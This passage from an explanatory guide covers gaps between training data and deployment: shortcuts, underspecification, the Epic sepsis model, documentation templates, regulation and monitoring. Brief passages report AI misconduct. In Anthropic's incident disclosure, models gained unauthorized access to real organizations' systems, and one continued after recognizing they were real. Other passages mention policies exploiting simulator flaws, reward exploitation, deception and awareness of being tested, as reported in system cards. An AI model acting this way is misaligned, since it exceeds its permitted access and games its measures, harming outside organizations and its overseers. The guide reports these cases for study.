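Later results were better. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study of 7,651 patients in the same national programme, from December 2018 to March 2020. The system read each photograph and recommended referrals on the spot, with an accuracy of 94.7% for vision-threatening retinopathy. This time, ungradable photographs were grounds for referral, as were retinopathy, swelling of the central retina and poor eyesight, and 31.5% of patients were referred. Regional specialists also checked every photograph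 as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show how safe the system would be without that check.

The usual sign of a condition missing from training is that errors or refusals cluster, for example at a single clinic, on one camera or with one kind of packaging. Another sign is inputs that a domain classifier assigns to deployment with near certainty.

### Shortcuts that hold only in the training data

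A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that other researchers reported in 2019. A model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. In deployment, the model would help make that judgment, so the lesions would not yet be marked.

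More photographs from the same clinics wouldn't solve this problem. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that aren't visible in the picture, so a model that uses it as a shortcut can score better on randomly held-back data than one that ignores it.

A team can test for a shortcut by changing the suspect feature and keeping everything else the same. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. Suppose packers had put a red sticker on many damaged parcels before the training photographs were taken. The team can photograph 100 damaged parcels with and without a sticker. If the classifier identifies 95 as damaged with the sticker and 60 without it, it has partly learned to detect stickers.

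### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

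*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means a randomly chosen stay with sepsis got a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Epic's fact sheet listed 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and frequently raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

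Several differences may have contributed, including a difference in labels, which is a form of concept shift. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

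Another possible cause was a shortcut in the model, which used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score after that order may be correct but comes too late to help. The Michigan researchers excluded these late scores.

The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests.

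Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare them, the researchers set each model's alert threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases:

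| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but at least 74% of the encounters it flagged were still false alarms. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expects. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, for whom the model has no reliable score. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

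All four sites had adjusted version 2 to their own patients, so the study can't separate the effect of local data from the effect of the better design. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

### People who change their behaviour

A model can also look better than it is when its alerts affect the data used to score it. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis if their organs were failing and a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which then help the alert count as correct.

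Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. The alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for many of the other 80, and 10 of those patients have failing organs for some other reason. The records will show 30 cases of sepsis, so the model appears to be right 30% of the time instead of 20%. But if an alert leads to early treatment and the patient's organs never fail, a useful alert counts as a false alarm.

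Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may have inflated their 2026 results, but don't show that this happened. The sepsis rate after launch matched the historical rate at every site, and doctors there were already used to alerts from version 1. This is reassuring, although the two effects could cancel out.

A sudden change at launch in recorded outcomes or people's decisions is therefore a warning sign. The parcel team can avoid part of the problem by having packers record their own judgment before they see the classifier's output.

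### Models that tie on the test but differ in use

Two models can get the same test score for different reasons. Suppose every dented parcel in the training photographs has both a crease (a = 1) and a shadow (b = 1), and every intact parcel has neither. A simple model computes

w₁a + w₂b

and calls the parcel damaged if the result is above 0.5. Any positive weights that add up to 1 classify every training photograph correctly. Now the warehouse installs softer lamps, which remove the shadows but not the creases, so a dented parcel scores w₁. A model with w₁ = 0.8 still finds every dent, while one with w₁ = 0.2 misses them all. Nothing in the training data or an ordinary test favours one over the other, so the random numbers that training starts from may decide which one the team gets.

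D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained ten copies of a model for diabetic retinopathy that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera didn't easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

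They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested them on the strongest artificial corruptions:

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. A larger model trained on far more images did better on every test, but the standard deviation across its copies was still 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

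Copies can also differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All had similar accuracy, but some linked professions to "man" or "woman" much more strongly than others did. The correlation between these links and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies.

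A team can check for underspecification by training several copies with different random starts and testing them on the conditions it is worried about. If all the copies fail in the same way, the likely cause is the data, as with the surgical ink. If some copies fail and others don't, the team can choose one that works, as long as it confirms the choice on fresh data. The team can also add training examples that separate the good solution from the bad one, such as creased parcels without shadows.

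### Policies that exploit errors in a simulator

A policy can also score well by exploiting a mistake in the simulator, as in the earlier example from *Physical AI*, where a part counted as inserted even if it wouldn't hold.

Errors in the physics can have the same effect. Suppose a simulator updates the position of a puck's centre every 0.01 seconds and registers a collision only if the centre is inside a barrier. At 3 metres per second, the puck moves 3 centimetres between updates, so it can jump across a barrier 2 centimetres thick. A robot that has to get the puck to the other side may learn to hit it hard instead of steering it around the barrier. With updates every 0.005 seconds, a puck at the same speed moves only 1.5 centimetres at a time, so the simulator registers the collision.

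A policy may be exploiting flaws in the simulator if its simulated score keeps rising while its real score stalls or falls, or if it fails after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a smaller time step or a different physics engine. Watching recordings of the highest-scoring attempts also helps, because a person can easily spot errors such as a puck passing through a wall.

### A difference between groups can mislead

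Even when a model clearly does worse for one group, the most obvious explanation may be wrong. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five image classifiers to detect malignant skin lesions, using HAM10000, a popular collection of 10,015 images, an estimated 5% of which show darker skin. They then tested the classifiers on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia, 107 of lighter skin and 58 of darker skin.

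"Predictive representativity" is a model's score for a group minus its score for everyone, and experts decide how large a difference is acceptable. One score used was precision, the share of lesions the model labels malignant that are malignant. ResNet-50's precision was 78.0% overall, 89.7% for lighter skin and 48.4% for darker skin, so the difference for darker skin was −29.6 points.

The paper's introduction interprets low precision as a greater risk of missing cancer, but low precision means more false alarms among the lesions the model flags. The published percentages imply these counts:

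| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 79 | 19 |
| Malignant lesions found | 70 (89%) | 15 (79%) |
| Benign lesions | 28 | 39 |
| False alarms | 8 (29%) | 16 (41%) |
| Precision | 70 / 78 = 90% | 15 / 31 = 48% |

Most of the difference in precision comes from the first row, the frequency of cancer. In the test set, 74% of the lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 33% of those on darker skin. If 74% of the lesions on darker skin had been malignant and the model's error rates for that group had stayed the same, its precision would have been 84%, so the frequency of cancer accounts for about 36 of the 41 points between the groups. As with the earlier decompositions, the result depends on which difference is adjusted first, and the other order gives about 30 points.

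The model also missed a larger share of cancers on darker skin, 21% compared with 11% on lighter skin. This could be a serious problem, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 19 malignant lesions on darker skin, the standard error for that group is about 9 points, so the test is too small to establish a difference or rule one out. In both groups, the model found a smaller share of cancers than the 99.4% it found on HAM10000's own test images.

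Morales-Forero and colleagues are right that including a group in proportion to its size doesn't guarantee good results for it. But before a team blames its training data for a difference in precision between groups, it should compare the groups' error rates separately for malignant and benign cases.

### Ranking the differences

To rank its list, the parcel team can estimate four numbers for each difference and multiply them:

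share of uses affected × added error × cost of an error × chance that nobody notices the error

Dim light affects 40% of photographs and adds 13 percentage points of error, so it causes 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 extra errors per 100 uses. (This is more than the 3.9-point rise calculated in the first section because the training mix already included some dim photographs.)

Suppose that 0.5% of parcels are foil pouches that contain lithium batteries. The training data had none, and the classifier's error rate on them is 60 percentage points higher than usual. That adds 0.005 × 60 = 0.3 errors per 100 uses. But a punctured battery can start a fire, so the team estimates that each error does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The harm per 100 uses is then 0.3 × 50 = 15, compared with 5.2 for dim light, so the battery pouches rank first.

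The last factor is the chance that an error goes unnoticed. Packers might catch half of the mistakes on dim photographs, because they can see the parcel, but few of the mistakes on punctures under the foil. The table also lists two more differences. A client now counts crushed corners as damage, and the new camera prints a date stamp on every picture.

| Difference | Share of uses | Added error | Errors per 100 uses | Relative cost | Chance nobody notices | Score |
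|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery pouches | 0.5% | 60 points | 0.3 | 50 | 90% | 13.5 |
| Crushed corners | 4% | 90 points | 3.6 | 1 | 90% | 3.2 |
| Dim light | 40% | 13 points | 5.2 | 1 | 50% | 2.6 |
| Date stamp | 75% | 0 points | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0 |

Crushed corners move ahead of dim light because the packers still use the old rule and rarely notice these errors. The date stamp comes last, although a domain classifier would detect it most easily.

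Many of these numbers will be guesses, so the team should check whether a different guess would change the order. The battery pouches rank first as long as an error on one is more than 12 times as bad as an ordinary error, so the team doesn't need to settle whether the right figure is 50 or 100.

When a condition is missing from training, its added error is the hardest number to guess, but a small trial can help. If the team photographs 20 dummy pouches and the classifier gets about 60% wrong, the standard error is 11 points. Even if the true added error were only 40 points, the pouches would score 9 and still rank first.

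The score measures harm but not how worthwhile a repair would be. New lamps might remove most of the dim-light errors cheaply, while collecting enough photographs of damaged battery pouches could take months. In the meantime, the team can send all such pouches to a person.

Multiplying by the share of uses also disadvantages small groups. Suppose a skin cancer model misses 10 more cancers per 100 in a group that accounts for 5% of cases. That adds only 0.5 missed cancers per 100 overall, so the difference may rank low even though people in that group get much worse service. Morales-Forero and colleagues argue that low prevalence doesn't justify neglecting a group, and suggest giving rare but critical groups more weight. A team can also set a maximum error rate for every group, whatever the ranking.

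### Differences that nobody has listed

The main weakness of this procedure is that it ranks only the differences someone has thought of. Missing information in a dataset can make a difference hard to see. For example, HAM10000 doesn't record skin tone, so its users couldn't compare error rates by skin tone on the original images even if they thought to.

People can also be wrong about how the test itself is set up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic says the models mostly mistook the live systems for part of the exercise, though one model continued after recognizing that they were real.

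The parcel team can estimate how much its list of differences leaves out by comparing predicted error with measured error. The error on bright photographs is 2%, and the differences in the table add 5.2, 3.6 and 0.3 points, which predicts a total error of 11.1% if they don't overlap. Suppose the team labels 1,000 random photographs from the warehouse under the client's new rule, and the classifier gets 14% wrong. The standard error is 1.1 points, so the extra 2.9 points are unlikely to be chance. Either some of the estimates are too low or something is missing from the list. The team should look for what is common among the mistakes that none of the listed differences explains.

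This check works for common problems, but it would have missed the battery pouches. They add only 0.3 points to the overall error, far too little to detect in a sample of 1,000. To find rare but serious differences, the team has to start from the worst things that could happen to a parcel and work back to their causes, as AIST recommends. It should also ask the packers and drivers what has gone wrong before, and investigate every serious mistake or near miss individually. One smouldering pouch is enough reason to add a row to the table, even if the team can't yet say how often pouches will smoulder.

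## Documenting the gap and keeping the record current

The parcel team now has a ranked list of differences between its training data and the warehouse. Most of the people who will need that list weren't there when the team made it. They include packers on the night shift, the manager of the next warehouse to adopt the classifier, and whoever maintains the software in two years.

### What a usable record contains

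A usable record starts with the operational domain. It then describes how the team gathered, labelled, filtered and prepared the data, including how it defined a correct answer. Each known difference between training and deployment gets its own entry, with its size, the evidence for it and what the team did about it. The record also lists what the team didn't test and the resulting limits on use.

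For the parcel classifier, the general part might look like this, again with invented details:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and owner | Version 2.1, October. The warehouse systems lead owns the record, and the night supervisor is the deputy |
| Operational domain | Boxes, padded envelopes and tubes in one warehouse, with either camera |
| Training data | 9,000 bright and 1,000 dim photographs from March to May, without the blurriest 20%. The same filter runs in the warehouse |
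| Labels | Two packers judged each parcel by the old damage rule, and a supervisor settled disagreements |
| Not tested | The holiday peak, temporary staff, any other warehouse |
| Limits on use | No battery pouches or transparent packaging. A packer confirms every "intact" result in the dim area |

The known differences come next:

| Difference | Size and evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Battery pouches | 0.5% of parcels, none in training. The classifier misjudged 12 of 20 dummy pouches | The barcode scanner sends them to a person |
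| Crushed corners | 4% of parcels. The classifier misjudged 37 of 40 under the client's new rule | Packers check corners by hand while the team relabels the training data |
| Dim light | 40% of photographs, 10% in training. The error rate is 15%, compared with 2% in bright light | New lamps in November |
| Date stamp | 75% of photographs. Covering the stamp changed none of 1,000 decisions | None |
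| Unexplained | The measured error is 14%, but the known differences predict 11.1% | The team is reviewing the extra mistakes |

The last row is a warning to staff at the next warehouse that the list is probably incomplete. It is easy to leave out because including it means the team must admit that it doesn't understand part of its own results.

The table's error rate for dim light is more useful than a general warning that the classifier "may perform worse in unusual conditions". That warning would mislead readers about dim light, which affects 40% of photographs and so isn't unusual, and it wouldn't tell a packer what to do. It also couldn't be proved wrong, whereas the table's figure of 15% would need correcting if someone labeled 200 dim photographs and found that the classifier misjudged 25% of them.

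Separate error rates also let other people estimate the rate for their own conditions. If 80% of photographs in a second warehouse are dim, its manager can expect an error rate of about 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.4%, before accounting for other differences between the warehouses. This assumes that the dim photographs there resemble the ones the team tested.

### What the main templates ask about the gap

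Several published templates cover parts of such a record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, groups its questions under motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote, is whether the data are a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether the sample represents that set and how the creators checked.

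However, the "larger set" need not be the deployment population. If the parcel team had drawn its 10,000 photographs at random from everything its cameras took in the spring, it could truthfully answer yes, but the sample would still have too few dim photographs for a warehouse that is darker in winter.

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model instead of a dataset. In them, developers list which factors could affect performance and which of those they evaluated. Any factor on the first list but not the second is untested. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed for language data in 2018, record who produced the text and who labelled it. This information helps readers judge two kinds of shift, because different speakers change the inputs and different labellers may change the correct answers.

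IBM researchers proposed a fourth template, the FactSheet, which covers a whole AI service. It includes the most direct question about the gap, which is about "the expected performance on unseen data or data with different distributions", as quoted in *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, a guidance page from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard designed a short set of questions to fit inside a datasheet. They ask for the purpose, the target population, the sampling method, and what "representative" means for that method. They then ask whether the data are representative or "good enough" for the purpose, and request measurements where possible and any known limitations.

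| Template | Describes | Most useful question about the gap | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Do the data represent the larger set they came from? | Whether that set resembles deployment |
| Data statement | Language data | Who wrote or spoke the text, and who labelled it? | The model's errors |
| Model card | A model | Which relevant factors did the developers evaluate? | How common each condition is in deployment |
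| FactSheet | A service | How well should it perform on different data? | Which differences actually exist |
| Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's questions | A dataset | Are the data good enough for the stated purpose? | The model's errors |

None of these templates includes a list of known differences with a size and an action for each, so teams that use them should add one.

### How completely developers fill them in

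Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, in *What's documented in AI?*. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card. Of these cards, 74.3% had something about training, but only 17.4% had anything under limitations and 15.4% under evaluation. About 30% of the limitations sections discussed the data, so only about 5% of all cards had a limitations section that did. The evaluation sections tended to give averages over a whole test set, which can hide a problem like the dim photographs.

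The 100 most downloaded models did better, with a limitations section on 39% of their cards and an evaluation section on 47%. But 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model wasn't intended for production.

Dataset documentation has a similar weakness, because a card can have every section filled in and still contain very little about the gap. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that among datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that people described a dataset's uses most fully and its collection and processing least fully.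 Readers need the collection and processing details to compare a dataset with deployment.

More recent models usually have a card, but the content is still uneven. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. In January 2026, 498 of them had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields. The safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test procedure or any failures the developers had observed.

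Among 500 popular models, Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance terms in its documentation. This is consistent with the earlier studies, which compared popular models and datasets with obscure ones. The developer mattered more. Documentation from Meta and Google had many such terms, while documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Counting terms is a crude measure, though, since a developer can mention many risks without testing for any of them.

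Many models learn partly from other models' outputs. Chae and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way, so a team that builds on such a model can't tell where the model's behaviour comes from. If the parcel team had started from a downloaded image model, its record would need to list any unknown training data as an untested condition.

### What NIST, the EU and the FDA ask for

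The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with a playbook of suggested actions. In the playbook, NIST advises organizations to "document differences between measurement setting and the deployment environment(s)". *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy organization EPIC, lists this action under Measure 2.3, which covers testing in conditions similar to deployment. NIST also suggests that organizations document the limits beyond which a system may not generalize, and log the input whenever someone tries to use the system outside those limits.

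A risk that remains after the repairs needs its own entry. *Manage*, another part of NIST's playbook, recommends documenting such risks and telling the organizations that buy or run the system about its known limitations. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The parcel classifier probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Three parts of the Act matter most here:

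- Article 10 covers the data. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. Developers must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.
- Article 13 covers the instructions for the organizations that use the system. These must state the accuracy the developer tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give performance for particular groups and specify the input data.
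- Annex IV covers the technical file that regulators can inspect. It includes where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them. It also includes relevant changes to the system and a plan for monitoring it after release.

Article 13's requirement to state circumstances that affect accuracy comes closest to requiring a list of known differences between training and deployment. A statement like "may perform worse in unusual conditions" would be a poor way to meet it, because it doesn't identify any particular circumstance.

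These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that companies explain how their data represent the patients the device is for, report performance for important subgroups, and plan how to monitor the device in use. It includes an example model card. Like other FDA guidance, it doesn't bind companies.

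Under separate FDA guidance from December 2024, a company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that lists the changes it intends to make later, the tests each change must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time. For example, a company could plan to retrain a model on images from a new scanner if it specifies the test set and the minimum accuracy in advance.

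### What "sufficiently representative" leaves open

Article 10 doesn't specify whether "representative" means proportional representativeness or coverage. If the parcel team's 1,000 dim photographs are enough for the classifier to learn from, the training set has good coverage of light levels. But its proportions are badly off, with 10% dim photographs instead of 40%. The same wording applies to training and test data, although the best mix may differ between them.

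Article 10 also doesn't list the variables that have to match. Its reference to the setting of use narrows the choice, since a system for Polish hospitals shouldn't rely entirely on data from patients in California. But no dataset can match a population on every variable, so someone still has to decide which ones, such as age, scanner model or time of day, matter for a given system.

"Sufficiently" also needs a threshold, and the Act gives no number. A threshold based on the data alone would be a poor choice, because a small difference in a dangerous variable can matter more than a large one in a harmless variable. For example, a different date stamp on half the photographs could have no effect, but parcels with batteries could start a fire even if they made up only 0.5% of the total.

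The Act relies partly on technical standards to supply such details, and some flexibility is reasonable in a law that covers both hiring software and medical scanners. In the meantime, a developer can state its own interpretation. The parcel team, for example, could write that its test set has at least 1,000 photographs for each combination of light and camera, and that it weights the results by two weeks of warehouse readings. A regulator who disagreed with that choice would at least know what it was.

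### What system cards include

Developers of the most capable AI models publish long reports called system cards when they release a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documentation for one model from each of five leading developers. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by outside organizations. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 described the whole system in the most detail, including its behaviour as an agent and its attempts to exploit faulty rewards. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. The topics and structure varied so much that a customer would struggle to compare the models.

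Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models score the public documentation of 50 models. The scoring gave safety topics the most weight. Several large developers scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Documentation of deceptive behaviour lost 148 of 200 possible points (4 per model), or 74%. The scores measure only whether the documentation covers a topic in detail, since the language models didn't check whether the statements were true.

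No item in the scoring system covers how the tests differ from real use. A developer could get full marks for describing its tests thoroughly without telling readers whether the results should carry over to deployment.

Some recent cards do include this information. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra compares replayed coding tasks with the original work on how often the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. The card for GPT-5.5 warns that forecasts from replayed conversations apply only to one point in time. Both statements are specific enough for an outsider to check or question.

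The results of OpenAI's replays are less useful to a company that wants to connect the model to its own software, because the replays didn't cover that kind of use. A hospital that builds an assistant on the model therefore has no measured failure rate for its own staff, records and tools. It has to test the model under those conditions and keep its own record of the results.

### Monitoring and revision

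A record that is accurate at release can be wrong a month later. Mamirov and colleagues note that major model updates rarely lead to documentation updates. Deployment conditions can also change even if the model doesn't. myctrl.tools' *MAP-2.3*, which reproduces part of NIST's playbook, includes advice to keep checking whether the original assumptions about deployment still hold.

NIST also suggests that organizations decide how much drift is acceptable. The parcel team can work this out from its error rates. The error rate is 13 percentage points higher for dim photographs than for bright ones, so each extra percentage point in the share of dim photographs adds 0.13 points to the overall error rate. If the team will tolerate a rise of 1 point, it should investigate when the share of dim photographs reaches about 48%, up from 40%. This threshold is more useful than a statistical alarm, which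 in a busy warehouse could go off after a change too small to matter.

Input monitoring won't reveal a new damage rule (see the section on measurement), so the team also needs fresh labels. Suppose it forecasts that the new lamps and relabelled data will reduce the overall error to 6%, and it labels 500 random photographs every month. The standard error of each monthly result is about 1.1 percentage points. Raising an alarm whenever a result was significant at the 5% level would give the team a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the forecast were exactly right. A limit of three standard errors avoids most false alarms, and the team would then act only when it found 46 or more mistakes in a month, an error rate of at least 9.2%.

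That limit makes smaller changes harder to detect. If the true error rose to 8%, the team would have only about an 18% chance of reaching 46 mistakes in a given month. It should therefore also combine results from several months. Over six months it would have 3,000 labelled photographs and a standard error of about 0.4 points, so an error of 8% would be easy to detect.

The team could write its triggers into the record like this:

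| Signal | How often | When to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dim photographs | Weekly | Above 48% |
| Photographs the filter refuses, by shift | Weekly | Any shift's rate doubles |
| 500 random photographs with new labels | Monthly | 46 or more mistakes, or a clear rise over six months |
| New camera, lamps, software, packaging or client rule | At each change | Always, before the change if possible |
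| Serious mistake or near miss | At each event | Always |

Several of these changes happen outside the software team. The person who negotiates with clients will hear about a stricter damage rule first, and the person who buys cameras will know about a new model before it arrives. Both need to know who owns the record. Partnership on AI also recommends having a plan for when the owner leaves.

A team may also want to set a date for reviewing the system even if nothing seems to have changed. In Partnership on AI's example, an update begins when a chosen measurement reaches a set level or after one year, whichever comes first. The team can enforce updates by refusing to install a new version of the classifier until someone has updated the record to match. It should keep old versions of the classifier and the record so that it can work out which model made a particular mistake and what the team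 knew at the time.

The team should also write down the error it forecasts for each condition before a change, and keep that forecast after measuring the actual error. OpenAI did this when it checked its forecasts after release, so readers know that one of them was 21 times too low. If the parcel team had replaced its forecast of 6% with the measured 9%, nobody would learn that the team tends to underestimate errors under new lamps.

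After a year or two, the team can also check whether its stated uncertainty was accurate. If it has made 20 forecasts with 95% ranges, about 19 of the ranges should contain the measured result. If only 12 do, the team should widen its ranges and be more cautious about any forecast it can't test yet.

### Cost, confidentiality and form-filling

The first objection to all this is the amount of work. Writing is the quicker part. For an experiment, Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed model cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. But the employee only described the models, and a record of the gap also needs measurements. Labelling 1,000 photographs or building 20 dummy battery pouches takes much longer. Mamirov and colleagues say that thorough documentation requires dedicated teams for safety tests, data sources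 and versions.

Much of that cost comes from testing rather than documentation, though. The parcel team needed the labelled photographs and dummy pouches to decide whether the classifier was safe to use. Once the team has the results, adding them to a table takes a few minutes. A small team can also test only the highest-ranked differences and list the rest as untested.

Language models can write a first draft, but they tend to leave things out, and they can't report results nobody measured, such as the error rate on dim photographs. In *MetaGAI* (2026), a test of automatically written cards, one of the best models invented almost no information but omitted 21% of what should have been included. Giving it more source material hardly helped. The models also did worse at describing datasets than at describing models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that many more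 sections stayed empty when the software couldn't read the paper about the model.

Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold some details. A customer who knows the classifier misses dents on tubes in dim light could damage a tube and then file a claim for it. Partnership on AI accepts that publishing test details can help people manipulate a system. Companies also want to protect their data sources and training methods.

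A team doesn't have to give everyone the same version of its documentation. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to publish documentation on many items but allow them to leave out details such as security weaknesses, especially if auditors can see those details. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes that developers with private data should still disclose what they tested, under which constraints and with how much statistical confidence. The parcel team can keep its photographs and exact thresholds private, but it can't reasonably withhold the limits on use from the packers, who have to follow them.

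Lawyers may worry that a written list of weaknesses will be used against the company, but Partnership on AI argues that clear limits can give a developer some protection when someone else misuses its model. That protection would be weaker if the developer had listed a serious danger and done nothing about it, which is a good reason to list an action next to each difference.

The best-supported objection is that documentation turns into form-filling. On the cards that Liang and colleagues studied, software had inserted standard text in 85% of the sections on environmental impact. They welcomed this because it makes more developers aware of their emissions. Automatic entries work well for quantities that software can measure, but a standard sentence about limitations is worse than an empty field because it looks as though someone has checked.

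*Datasheets for Datasets* warns that its questions are "not intended to serve as a checklist" and recommends reading them before collecting any data, when the answers can still change the plan. If the parcel team had asked in February which light levels its photographs would cover, it could have taken more on the night shift.

There is little direct evidence that better records prevent failures. Liang and colleagues found that adding detailed model cards was followed by a moderate rise in downloads, but they didn't measure whether people used the models more safely. The case for keeping a record therefore depends on whether people act on it. The row about battery pouches is worth keeping because a barcode scanner now diverts the pouches. If a field has never affected what anyone tests, repairs or refuses to do, the team can delete it and spend the time saved on labelling more photographs.
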